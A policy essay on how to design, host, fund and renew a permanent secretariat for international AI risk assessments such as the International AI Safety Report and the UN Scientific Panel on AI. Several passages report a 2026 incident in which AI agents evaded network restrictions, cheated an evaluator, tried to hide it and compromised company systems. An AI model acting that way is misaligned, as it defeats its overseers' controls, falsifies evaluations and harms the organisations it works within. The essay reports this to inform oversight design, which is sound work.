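# A permanent international secretariat for independent AI risk assessment: its design and the choice of host organisation

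## International AI risk assessments and the offices that run them

In an international AI risk assessment, experts from many countries review existing research on the dangers of AI and set out what researchers know, how firmly they know it, and what they dispute. The assessment does not tell governments what to do. Two initiatives now publish such assessments. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems, such as chatbots and the agents built on them, that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Panel, is a group of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026.

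Most of the scientists involved have jobs elsewhere, so a paid staff, the secretariat, recruits them, sets the timetable, sends drafts out for review, checks the references and publishes the result. Both efforts currently borrow their secretariats, one largely from a British ministry and the other from several UN offices. Anyone who wants to replace them with a permanent office must decide what it should do, who should pay for it, how to protect the findings from pressure, and which organisation should house it.

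### How assessing differs from testing, standard-setting and regulating

When the UN General Assembly created the UN Panel, it defined an assessment in the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) as work "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The people who write an assessment therefore do not run experiments of their own.

An incident from the summer of 2026 shows how the work is divided between producing evidence and assessing it. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, produced new evidence by investigating what the agents had done. The UN's Independent International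 Scientific Panel on AI then used METR's investigation, both companies' disclosures and wider research to write a short assessment of the risk that people lose control of such agents. According to its summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers and recommends none of them.

If a government wanted one of those options, such as a system for reporting incidents, a standards body could write a common format for companies' reports. A regulator could make reporting compulsory and fine companies that did not report. The Panel can do neither, since the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* says it will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

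These limits affect what kind of office an assessment needs. An assessment body needs people who can read, argue, edit and meet deadlines. That makes it cheaper than a testing laboratory, which needs computing power and access to models, often before their release, or a regulator, which needs inspectors and the force of law. It is also easy to fit inside another organisation. Its reports can still harm someone's interests, because the choice of subject directs attention. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, complained that the Panel had treated a failure of corporate conduct as a technical fault in the models, and that the Panel itself was opaque.

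### Scientists, secretariat, host organisation and host country

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) is a simple example because its opening pages list all its contributors by role.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the report. He wrote it with a team of more than 30 people, including two lead writers and three chapter leads. These scientists had full discretion over the content. Another 14 people made up the secretariat. Nine worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded.

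A host organisation is the body inside which a secretariat sits and whose legal status, payroll and rules it uses. Here the main host is the UK AI Security Institute, and Mila is a smaller second host. Because of this arrangement, the British Crown owns the copyright in the report. The publication number belongs to a series of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's parent ministry, and readers send questions to an address at that ministry.

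The host country is the state in which the secretariat has its offices, which is the United Kingdom for the nine and Canada for the five. Choosing a national institute as host also settles the country, whereas an international organisation may be able to place the secretariat in one of several countries. If the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with headquarters in Paris, took over the secretariat, it might keep the staff in Paris or negotiate an office in another country. The employer and the staff rules would be the same either way, but visas, taxes and the jurisdiction of local courts might differ.

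The division between scientists and secretariat takes the most care of these divisions in practice, because staff can affect a text without writing any of it. They can do so by proposing reviewers, or by condensing several hundred comments into a list for an author.

### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, 30 nations agreed to develop an international and independent report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. Britain, as host of the summit, commissioned Bengio to deliver it and supplied a secretariat from its AI Safety Institute, as the UK government set out on its page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). (The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.)

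The participating governments have an advisory role through the Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts and advises the Chair. Thirty countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations each have a representative on the panel. The UK government notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024) sets out the working rules and how to handle disagreement. Under the rules, authors should try for consensus, acknowledge where and why experts differ, and present the debate objectively. Where differences persist, authors can note the dissenting views in the text.

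An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul. The first full report followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. One hundred AI experts worked on it, including the representatives of the 30 countries and three international organisations. It covered what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques exist to reduce those risks. The secretariat organised the review, which included comments from companies and civil society groups, and the Chair and writers decided what to use. The British government says that neither industry nor governments influenced the content. That may well be right, but the same government commissioned the report and employed the people who ran the review.

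A yearly report soon proved too slow. In the foreword to the *First Key Update* (2025), a shorter paper on new evidence about capabilities and risks, the team explained that AI can change significantly within months and sometimes weeks. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on safeguards and risk management, followed that November. It reported, among other things, that at least 12 companies had written safety frameworks, more than double the number a year before. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the same small office guided four publications to completion, two of them full-length. It had 13 named staff in November and 14 in February.

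The second full report again drew on more than 100 experts. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers incorporated the comments they thought right.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) differed from the first report in its scope and in the membership of its advisory panel. It covered only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the new UN Panel instead of overlapping with it. The *Second Key Update* had counted 30 countries on the advisory panel, while the 2026 report counted 29, plus the UN, the OECD and the EU. The published list includes China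 but not the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies.

### The UN Panel

The UN Panel took longer to set up. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General convened a temporary advisory body on AI, which proposed a scientific panel in its final report the following year. Governments took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation adopted in September 2024. After negotiations over the details, the General Assembly established the Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025.

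The Panel's mandate is to produce one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, with shorter thematic briefs whenever its members think them necessary. The Panel presents the yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting created by the same resolution as the Panel. The mandate excludes military uses, but its scope is still much wider than that of the International AI Safety Report because it gives opportunities as much weight as risks.

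Membership also differs. Governments nominate people to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, while the Chair leads a separate team of writers. For the UN Panel, the Secretary-General ran an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025, and over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied for 40 seats. The General Assembly had ruled out UN employees and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The Secretary-General's list had 19 women and 21 men, from all five of the UN's regional groups. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could bias them.

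The consensus of August had broken down by the time the Assembly appointed the Panel's members. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the Panel but suspected that Russia's nominee had a conflict of interest. Two Americans still took seats, according to the list of countries in *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), which reports on UN meetings. The members' terms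 run until 11 February 2029.

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. Bengio therefore leads both of the world's AI assessments, one alone and one jointly. This probably helps the two avoid conflicts, but he has to divide his time between them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed and in time for the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI and its economic effects to human rights, child safety and governance. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The Panel describes the report as the beginning of its work and plans the next annual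 report for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

The first thematic brief, on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, followed on 21 September, some two months after the events it covers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released it as an "advance unedited version" while heads of government were in New York for the General Assembly. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio argued that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The brief gives no probability for a severe loss of control, but it points out that stopping the agents in this incident does not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

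### Two reports without a settled office

Both efforts have shown that they can recruit well-known scientists and publish on time. The offices behind them are less secure. Britain has agreed to provide the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report only until the participating countries agree on a long-term host, and three years after the Bletchley summit the staff still work in a British government institute and in the Chair's own research institute. If one ministry changed its priorities, the larger part of that team could shrink.

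The UN Panel appears to have a more secure formal status, since its FAQ calls it a standing mechanism of the United Nations, but the General Assembly created it without a budget of its own. The resolution has the Secretary-General find support "within existing resources and mandates" and encourages states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. The UN's technology office coordinates a secretariat that includes staff from two other UN agencies. If those agencies recall their staff or the voluntary contributions stop, the panel's 40 scientists will still have a report due every year but too few staff to help them write it.

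## Deciding whether the body should be permanent and writing its mandate

The call for a permanent office predates the first full International AI Safety Report. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on what should follow the interim edition. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) drew on that discussion and proposed a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, controlled by independent scientists. It would resemble the British-run report but have a permanent home, resources committed for the long term and a lasting mandate.

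A body can have a lasting mandate, staff or money without having the others. The British-run report has had staff and money since 2023 but no lasting mandate, while the UN Panel has a mandate with no end date but no budget of its own. Calling a body "permanent" in its founding text will not secure all three, so its designers have to secure each one separately.

### What a temporary office loses

One argument for making the body permanent is that its work has to be repeated. Governments that want to coordinate on AI need a common account of its risks, and the technology changes so quickly that scientists must update the account at least once a year. Each update is laborious because much important AI research appears outside peer-reviewed journals, so authors have to check its quality themselves, and because companies hold most of the current data on the leading systems. Pouget and colleagues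 concluded that an international organisation would probably have to take over Britain's role.

Britain's temporary secretariat helped complete four publications in 13 months, so a temporary office can evidently do hard work on a deadline while one government keeps funding it. The case for permanence therefore has to rest on losses that build up over several editions or appear when the work is handed over.

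The clearest of these is time. Before a new body can publish anything, it has to win support, negotiate its terms, hire staff and settle how it will work. The UN Panel went through this in 2026. Its members had never worked together, and they agreed on the structure of their report in Madrid in April, less than three months before the deadline. Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, told the General Assembly that they had roughly a month to argue everything out, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The Panel called its report preliminary. A body that dissolved after each report would face a similar start every time, and staff on expiring contracts would have good reason to leave early.

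Without permanent staff, records are also at risk. The AI summits have had no such staff, and each host government has organised its own summit. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) warned that such light arrangements can lead to irregular record-keeping and lost knowledge. This would harm an assessment more than a summit. If one edition rates a risk higher than the last, readers need to know whether the evidence changed or only the authors did, which they can learn from old drafts, reviewers' comments and lists of rejected sources.

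A permanent office could build trust with companies, which are probably more willing to share unpublished data with people they have dealt with before. But the present secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, which has close ties to the industry and expertise that Pouget and colleagues thought the UN would find difficult to replicate. Moving the report to a permanent host could therefore weaken some existing relationships with companies, which a permanent office is meant to protect.

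Dependable dates matter because people plan around them. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to present risk management frameworks at the next summit in Paris, and Velasco and colleagues credit the summits' regular schedule with turning discussions into commitments. The International AI Safety Report has so far been published before each summit. If the summits became irregular, the report would need its own fixed publication date.

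### What permanence risks

A permanent mandate can lock in the wrong scope. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) calls AI "a moving target", and in recent years the term has shifted from machine learning to generative AI and then to agents. A mandate written in early 2023 to cover chatbots would have missed the agents behind the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. The International AI Safety Report could narrow its scope between its first and second full editions partly because no treaty had fixed that scope.

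Careful drafting can reduce this problem. Velasco and colleagues define "advanced AI" as systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most powerful ones available, so the definition keeps up with the technology. Flexible working methods also help. The IPCC, which assesses climate science, keeps the same working groups from one report to the next, whereas IPBES, which assesses biodiversity, forms and dissolves them as demand changes. However, Pouget and colleagues report that this flexibility made IPBES less consistent and less relevant to policy.

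A permanent body can also outlive its use. Its staff have jobs to defend, and few governments will put diplomatic effort into closing a small office. The UN's temporary advisory body on AI avoided this problem by disbanding once it had delivered its proposals. A temporary body suits a question that experts can answer once, but the risks of AI need to be reassessed every year. The same organisation need not do this forever.

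For the summits, Velasco and colleagues recommended a small core team that stays on from one summit to the next, with each host country adding its own people. They argued that creating a formal secretariat too early would use up resources and reduce flexibility. (Bengio was one of the 30 co-authors, who did not all endorse every recommendation.) This advice only partly applies to an assessment. A summit host brings political energy in return for freedom to set the agenda, but if an assessment's agenda changed with every host, its results would be hard to compare from year to year. On balance, the better design is a permanent office with permanent methods and records, whose scope governments must revisit at fixed intervals.

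### Three forms of secretariat

*Safer together*, a late 2024 article by members of the think tank The Future Society, compares three ways to house a secretariat for the international network of AI safety institutes, to which the British institute belongs. The network coordinates research and testing, so the table's last column, on what each form would mean for a yearly assessment, is an inference from the article's points.

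| Form | Advantages | Drawbacks | Effect on a yearly assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating between countries, as in the G7 | Countries share the work and the influence, and each host brings its own specialism | Priorities drift and knowledge disappears at each change | A new team learns the job while a report is due |
| Fixed in one country | Steady leadership, existing offices and contacts | Other countries may suspect the host of promoting its own priorities | Quick to start, but dependent on one government |
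| Inside an international organisation | Wider credibility, legal immunity, a formula for sharing costs | Slow procedures, less focus on the most advanced systems, slower dealings with companies | Survives a change of policy in one capital, but may publish late |

Rotating the secretariat among hosts is the weakest choice for an office that must publish every year. If it moved annually, each host would spend much of its turn hiring. Turns of three or four years would only ease the problem, because files and experienced staff would still have to move. Countries that want a share of the influence can rotate other things, such as the chair or the place where authors meet.

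The other two forms differ less than they seem to. *Safer together* gives the World Bank as its example of a secretariat fixed in one country, but the World Bank is also an international organisation, with headquarters in Washington. Every office has to be in some country, so its location matters less than who employs the staff and who can close it. The International AI Safety Report currently depends on a national government for both, which allowed it to start quickly but has left it exposed to that government's decisions.

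An international organisation spreads that dependence over many governments, but not evenly. China does not belong to the OECD, for example, and Velasco and colleagues note that trust in a formal secretariat can suffer because of its host organisation's membership. Founders could also combine the forms by housing a permanent core of editors and record-keepers in an international organisation and borrowing additional staff from national institutes.

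### The founding instrument

The legal form of a mandate affects how soon work can start and how easily someone can stop it. One government can commission a report by itself. Britain did so at Bletchley, and an interim edition came out six months later. It also set the procedures unilaterally and gave the Chair full editorial control, for an initial period of one year.

The UN took 21 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to a first report. Costa Rica and Spain, which led the negotiations over the AI Scientific Panel's terms, circulated a first draft in March 2025 and four revisions between May and July (CADE, *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, 2025). This slow process gave the Panel a mandate that every UN member state had accepted at the time.

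A treaty would bind governments more firmly than the other options, but each country would have to ratify it, and AI could change a great deal in the meantime. The governing body of an existing organisation can also set up an assessment by its own decision. This is probably the best compromise for a permanent office, since the founders avoid creating a new legal entity and no single minister can revoke the decision.

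### Resolution 79/325, clause by clause

The UN Panel's founding text is four pages long and has twelve numbered paragraphs, about half of them on the Global Dialogue. Because it is so short, it is easy to see what happens when a mandate leaves a matter undecided.

The UN General Assembly confined the Panel to "the non-military domain". The limit is in the resolution's preamble, which normally gives background, but the Panel treats it as binding. When Russia raised military applications in June 2026, Bengio replied that the Panel's mandate was to avoid them. He added that criminals and terrorists could use the same AI skills, so the Panel does cover cyberattacks. Many capabilities have both civilian and military uses, and a mandate that excludes "military AI" without further explanation invites a dispute over each of them. A safer wording would exclude the military's use of AI but expressly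 include the underlying capabilities.

**Opportunities, risks and impacts.** Paragraph 1 lists these three subjects without weighting them, so the Assembly avoided an argument about priorities and left it to the Panel's scientists. India told the Panel in June 2026 that it should devote equal attention to the benefits for developing countries. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, asked why the Preliminary Report put catastrophic risk ahead of the harms that existing systems already cause.

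Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, had suggested fixing four working groups in advance: capabilities and risks, impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. The Assembly instead let the Panel set up groups "as needed", and the members created seven. A body that assesses only risk would have a simpler mandate, but it would still draw complaints. Ireland's representative recorded a dissent in the interim International AI Safety Report because its tone seemed excessively negative.

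**One yearly report plus briefs.** The UN General Assembly asked the Panel for one summary report a year, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". The Panel reads this broadly and publishes the briefs separately, although a literal reading would allow them to be chapters of the report. The phrase "as it deems necessary" also lets the Panel choose the subjects without asking permission. In June the European Union proposed nine subjects, and Ressa named several that the Panel had discussed, including the environment and child safety. The freedom to choose has already proved useful, because the first brief covered the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and responded to events that the founders could not have foreseen.

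**Audience and dates.** The co-chairs may update the General Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views", and they present the annual report at the Global Dialogue. A draft circulated in June 2025 provided for only one such exchange (United Nations, 2025). Governments can comment at these meetings, but they do not approve the report's text.

Linking the report to the Dialogue guarantees an audience but lets others set the deadline. The Dialogue takes place alongside larger UN meetings, so the Panel had less than five months for its first report and ten for its second. A mandate could instead fix a publication month and invite the Dialogue to use the latest report.

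The members' three-year terms all end on 11 February 2029. The resolution has no rule on reappointment, doesn't stagger the terms and makes no provision for members to stay until their successors arrive. If the General Assembly were late with the next appointments, the Panel would still exist but have no members. Even if the Assembly acted on time, the Panel might again have to start with 40 new members.

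Under paragraph 12, the last in the resolution, the continuation of the terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon by the General Assembly" at a review of the Global Digital Compact in its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The Assembly could therefore make no decision, and the paragraph does not state what would happen then. The natural reading is that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would continue, since the resolution contains no end date, and the Panel describes itself as standing. A government that wanted to end the Panel could still argue that the terms of reference lapse unless the Assembly decides to continue them.

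The paragraph also sets no test of success and requires no independent evaluation. If the review takes place early in the session, governments will have seen only one preliminary report, one full report and a few briefs. They will also be deciding about the Dialogue and discussing wider priorities for AI governance. Earlier drafts of the resolution had called for a formal declaration or a further resolution on those priorities, an idea CADE describes as contentious. The Panel's future could become a bargaining chip in that larger argument. The Panel has broad support, but UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the United States registered a "strong objection" to it "as currently constituted".

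### The missing rules of procedure

The resolution does not specify how the Panel should take decisions, review drafts or handle disagreement, because the negotiators could not agree on operating principles. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, has described how his side wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the Panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he calls the resulting resolution vague. In the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member governments decides the rules, and a smaller elected bureau administers them. The UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to decide the rules as well as administer them.

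When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the British delegate urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed.

By June the Panel had at least developed some working practices, which Bengio and Ressa described to the Assembly. Members ranked the seven working groups by preference and joined those where they could contribute most. Every member can read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. Each group has a volunteer facilitator who keeps the schedule but has no extra say over content. An editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, makes urgent decisions between the weekly meetings of the full Panel. At the end, each member reads the whole report and either signs off or records a disagreement, which the Panel would print at the back. Members cannot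 veto the majority view. None of them recorded a disagreement with the first report.

These arrangements are sensible, and the Panel worked them out quickly without governments present, but they leave important points open. The United Nations report represents a "broad consensus", but the Panel has not explained how many members that takes. Ressa told the Assembly that seeking agreement among 40 people had pulled the text towards the centre, so governments were receiving "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Readers cannot see where individual members would have gone further. In July, Tucker and colleagues asked the Panel to publish how it weighs evidence, chooses priorities and treats minority views. The Panel appears not to have published a full set of rules since then, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* has had public principles and procedures from early on.

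Because these habits are unwritten, the members who take over in 2029 could also drop the final sign-off without breaking any rule. An outsider who thought the Panel had treated evidence unfairly would have no written rule to cite.

Governments can require a body to have rules without writing the rules themselves, as the European Union did for the panel of independent experts that supports enforcement of its AI Act. The regulation *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) lets the experts adopt their own rules by simple majority and requires the rules to cover certain subjects, including voting, and the panel to review them at least every two years. However, the experts can adopt rules only on a proposal from their secretariat and with its agreement. This gives the staff a veto, which would suit an independent assessment badly. A better version would let the scientists decide alone,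 list the subjects that their rules must cover (sources, outside review, voting, dissent and corrections) and set a deadline of perhaps six months for publishing the rules.

### How long the IPCC and IPBES were meant to last

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the IPCC in 1988, and governments founded IPBES in Panama City in 2012. Neither body has an end date. Both rely on regular reviews, which they keep separate from decisions about whether the body should continue.

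The IPCC's governing principles call for their own review at least every five years. The founding text of IPBES provides for independent reviews of the whole platform at intervals its plenary chooses. Pouget and colleagues report that one such review, in 2019, suggested that IPBES should do more to engage important stakeholders and feed its work into policy. The reviewers could be frank because the platform's existence did not depend on their findings.

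Governments can also change the subjects and methods of the IPCC and IPBES between assessment cycles, which Oweke puts at six to seven years for the IPCC and three for IPBES. A yearly AI report has no such break, since work on the next edition begins almost as soon as the last one is out, so its mandate has to provide for a review. The plenaries of the IPCC and IPBES also meet regularly and can correct a rule that works badly, whereas the UN Panel has no governing body of its own to do so.

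### A model renewal clause

The following draft is for a permanent AI assessment body that reports yearly and whose members serve three-year terms. "The Assembly" stands for whichever body founds it.

> 1. This mandate has no end date.
> 2. Every four years the Assembly shall appoint independent reviewers, none of whom has worked for the body, its host organisation or its main funders in the past five years. The reviewers shall publish their report.
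> 3. The reviewers shall examine whether later evidence supported the body's findings, whether its reports appeared on time and who used them. They shall also advise on whether the scope still fits the technology and whether another organisation could do the work better.
> 4. Within six months of the report's publication, the Assembly may, by a two-thirds majority, change the scope or close the body. If the Assembly takes no decision, the mandate continues unchanged until the next review.
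> 5. One-third of the members' terms shall end each year. Members shall stay in office until the Assembly appoints their successors.
> 6. If the Assembly closes the body, the secretariat shall have twelve months to publish the assessment in progress and archive its records, protecting confidential data.

The default in point 4 is the main departure from paragraph 12 of the UN resolution. Governments often fail to decide because an agenda is full or one country is obstructing, and neither is a good reason for an assessment to stop. The default favours the existing body, so point 3 requires the reviewers to ask whether another body could do better. Governments could still ignore a damning answer, but they would have to do so publicly.

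A four-year interval gives reviewers several yearly reports to judge and lets them compare the earliest findings with what happened afterwards. Nobody will be able to make that comparison properly for the UN Panel in 2027. AI changes quickly, so a longer interval would risk leaving an outdated scope in place.

The two-thirds majority required to close the body or change its scope protects it after an unwelcome report. If the rule covered only closure, a bare majority could keep the office open but remove the report's subject from its scope. The General Assembly already requires two-thirds for its most important questions. Morse and colleagues relied on that practice when they proposed that a council of 40 states should approve the UN Panel's yearly report by two-thirds. The model clause uses the same majority to protect the body and gives governments no vote on findings.

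Staggered terms keep experienced members on the panel every year, although some of the first members would need shorter or longer terms to start the rotation. Members stay until their successors arrive, so governments cannot empty the panel by delaying appointments. The twelve months in point 6 would give a successor time to take over the records and unfinished work.

How firmly the clause binds governments depends on the founding instrument. The General Assembly can replace its earlier resolutions, so the two-thirds rule in a UN resolution would be more a political commitment than a legal barrier. The rule would be much harder to set aside in a treaty, or in the statutes of an organisation whose members could amend them only by a similar majority.

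## Planning the secretariat's work and staff for one reporting year

Even a permanent secretariat has only twelve months to produce each yearly report. The closest thing to a published manual for this work is the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which contains the principles and procedures behind the International AI Safety Report. Under these rules, the Chair makes the final decisions on the report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, down to the wording. The secretariat handles the administration and must deliver a good report on time.

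The rules date from February 2024 and call for a review before any further report. But by July 2025, when the second full report was already in preparation, the only update logged on the *International AI Safety Report* notice was a new list of advisers. A permanent office would need fuller rules, because the existing ones do not cover translation or correction and do not require anyone to answer reviewers' comments.

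A workable calendar would give two months to questions and recruitment, four to evidence and drafting, three to review, and one each to sign-off, translation and release.

### Where support ends and authorship begins

Two of the secretariat's duties come close to authorship. Its staff coordinate edits after the Expert Advisory Panel has commented and advise the Chair on making the report suitable for policymakers. An officer who shortens a paragraph for a minister can easily cut a condition without which the finding is not true.

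The UN Panel defines its secretariat's role more loosely. The secretariat does not direct the science, but it provides "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). This support could range from a literature search to a first draft.

Under a stricter rule, staff could propose any change but could themselves make only those that don't affect the meaning, such as spelling and formatting corrections. An author would accept or refuse all other changes, and the office would keep both versions.

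### Agreeing the questions

Two advisers helped Bengio plan the second full report from February to July 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The report came out the following February, so writing, review and production took about seven months. A permanent office could plan faster because most questions carry over from one year to the next.

The secretariat collects proposals for subjects from governments, researchers and the public, groups them, and notes how much new research has appeared on each. Only the scientists choose which subjects to include. They should publish a sentence or two on why they included each one and why they turned down the main alternatives.

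If the secretariat does not explain why it chose a subject, readers may dispute the choice instead of the findings. Tucker and colleagues asked why the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had devoted its first brief to the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident rather than another. METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The Panel describes the case as one of the clearest real-world warnings yet, which is a reason for choosing it, but a short published comparison with other incidents would have answered the question better.

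### Recruiting the chair, writers and reviewers

The British government chose Bengio, who then appointed the writers. In a permanent body, the secretariat can advertise the chair's post and check that candidates are eligible, but it should not vote on the choice of chair, because the chair will oversee its work. The chair and senior scientists then pick the writers from a longlist that the staff prepare.

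Managing reviewers takes more administrative work than managing writers. The 2026 report had 33 writers besides Bengio, alongside 24 senior advisers, about 70 informal reviewers, 30 civil society groups, 18 companies and the government nominees. SaferAI, a nonprofit, is listed as both a chapter lead's employer and a reviewing organisation. The staff need a register that shows such overlaps, so that nobody reviews a colleague's chapter.

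When recruitment fails, seats are left visibly empty. In July 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*'s list of advisers still had "awaiting nomination" beside Australia and the Philippines, although both had joined by the time the report appeared. The list also gave South Korea's nominee exactly the same job title as Nigeria's, which is almost certainly a copying error.

The nominees ranged from computer scientists to a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce. A government may have good reasons to send a lawyer, but the secretariat should then ask for a technical deputy who can comment on the science.

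### Gathering evidence that nobody has reviewed

The British rules allow authors to use work that has not been peer reviewed if it is "high-quality". The rules include no test of quality, so each author has to use their own.

Only the scientists decide whether a source is good enough and how much weight it deserves, but the secretariat's staff can make those judgements easier to check. For each source, they can save a dated copy, since company web pages change, and record who paid for the work, whether the data are public and whether anyone has repeated the result.

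The IPCC's experience shows why the record matters. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a multinational group of science academies, reviewed how the IPCC worked. Its report, *Climate Change Assessments, Review of the Processes & Procedures of the IPCC*, found that IPCC authors did not document how they selected the information they assessed. It recommended that they also record that they had considered the full range of thoughtful views, even those they left out.

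When citation checking fails, a reader who follows a citation finds a dead link, a press release, or a paper that does not support the sentence. Staff can catch most of these errors by opening every source before the review begins. If a report has 1,000 references and each check takes half an hour, the work takes 500 hours, or about 14 weeks for one person.

### Company data and trusted intermediaries

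The interim International AI Safety Report relied entirely on published sources and had no way to take in companies' unpublished data. Pouget and colleagues suggested using a trusted intermediary, an organisation that receives data from companies, removes the sensitive parts and passes on the rest. The data could include test results, usage figures and observed harms.

For a yearly report, the arrangement could work as follows.

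1. The scientists write a precise question, such as how many times per thousand test runs an AI agent got round a network restriction.
2. The secretariat turns it into a standard request with fixed definitions, and the intermediary sends the same request to every company.
3. The intermediary's staff compare each answer with a sample of the company's own records. They choose the sample themselves.
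4. They remove names, customer details and anything that would help an attacker, and combine the companies' figures.
5. The secretariat receives the combined figures with a note on method. It publishes the request and a list of the companies that answered or refused.
6. The scientists decide whether to use the result, and tell readers that they have not seen the raw data.

Anonymising is difficult because there are so few leading companies. If only two contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. The intermediary should therefore release a total only when at least three companies contribute and no single company accounts for nearly all of it. Under this rule, the answers to some questions will not be publishable.

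The summer's incident showed that companies can give outsiders access. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Each researcher would have had to read nearly 3,900 a day to cover them all, so an intermediary needs good software as well as access. The visit also concerned one company and one incident that was already public, whereas a yearly report needs comparable data from several companies, including data on incidents that never reached the news.

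Companies may withhold data or select what flatters them. To encourage accurate disclosure, Pouget and colleagues mention legal reporting requirements and "safe harbours", which protect a company from penalties for what it discloses in good faith. A routine incident log would also help. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to record incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. An intermediary could then draw its sample from the log instead of relying on what a company remembered or offered.

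AI safety institutes are obvious candidates for the intermediary role, since some already test unreleased models. Those with regulatory powers are less suitable, because a company may hesitate to give evidence to a body that can fine it. Whichever body is chosen, it should be separate from the secretariat, so that the secretariat never holds the raw data and can neither leak them nor be forced by a court to hand them over.

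If the references show that every figure about the newest systems comes from a company announcement, the intermediary is adding nothing and the arrangement is failing.

### Drafting

The scientists write the text, while the secretariat keeps the master copy, maintains a glossary and follows up on late chapters. Bengio said in the United Nations briefing that most members of the UN Panel attended two or three meetings a week before the first report. Paid staff could take over scheduling from the Panel's volunteer facilitators and leave the scientists more time to read.

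Staff can also check that authors express uncertainty consistently. In the IPCC's 2007 assessment, one working group relied mainly on probabilities, with "extremely likely" meaning above 95 per cent. Another used a confidence scale on which "high confidence" meant about eight chances in ten of being right. The third described the amount of evidence and the level of agreement. The InterAcademy Council found that some authors had attached "high confidence" to statements too vague to refute. Staff can flag such statements, but only the authors can decide how confident they are.

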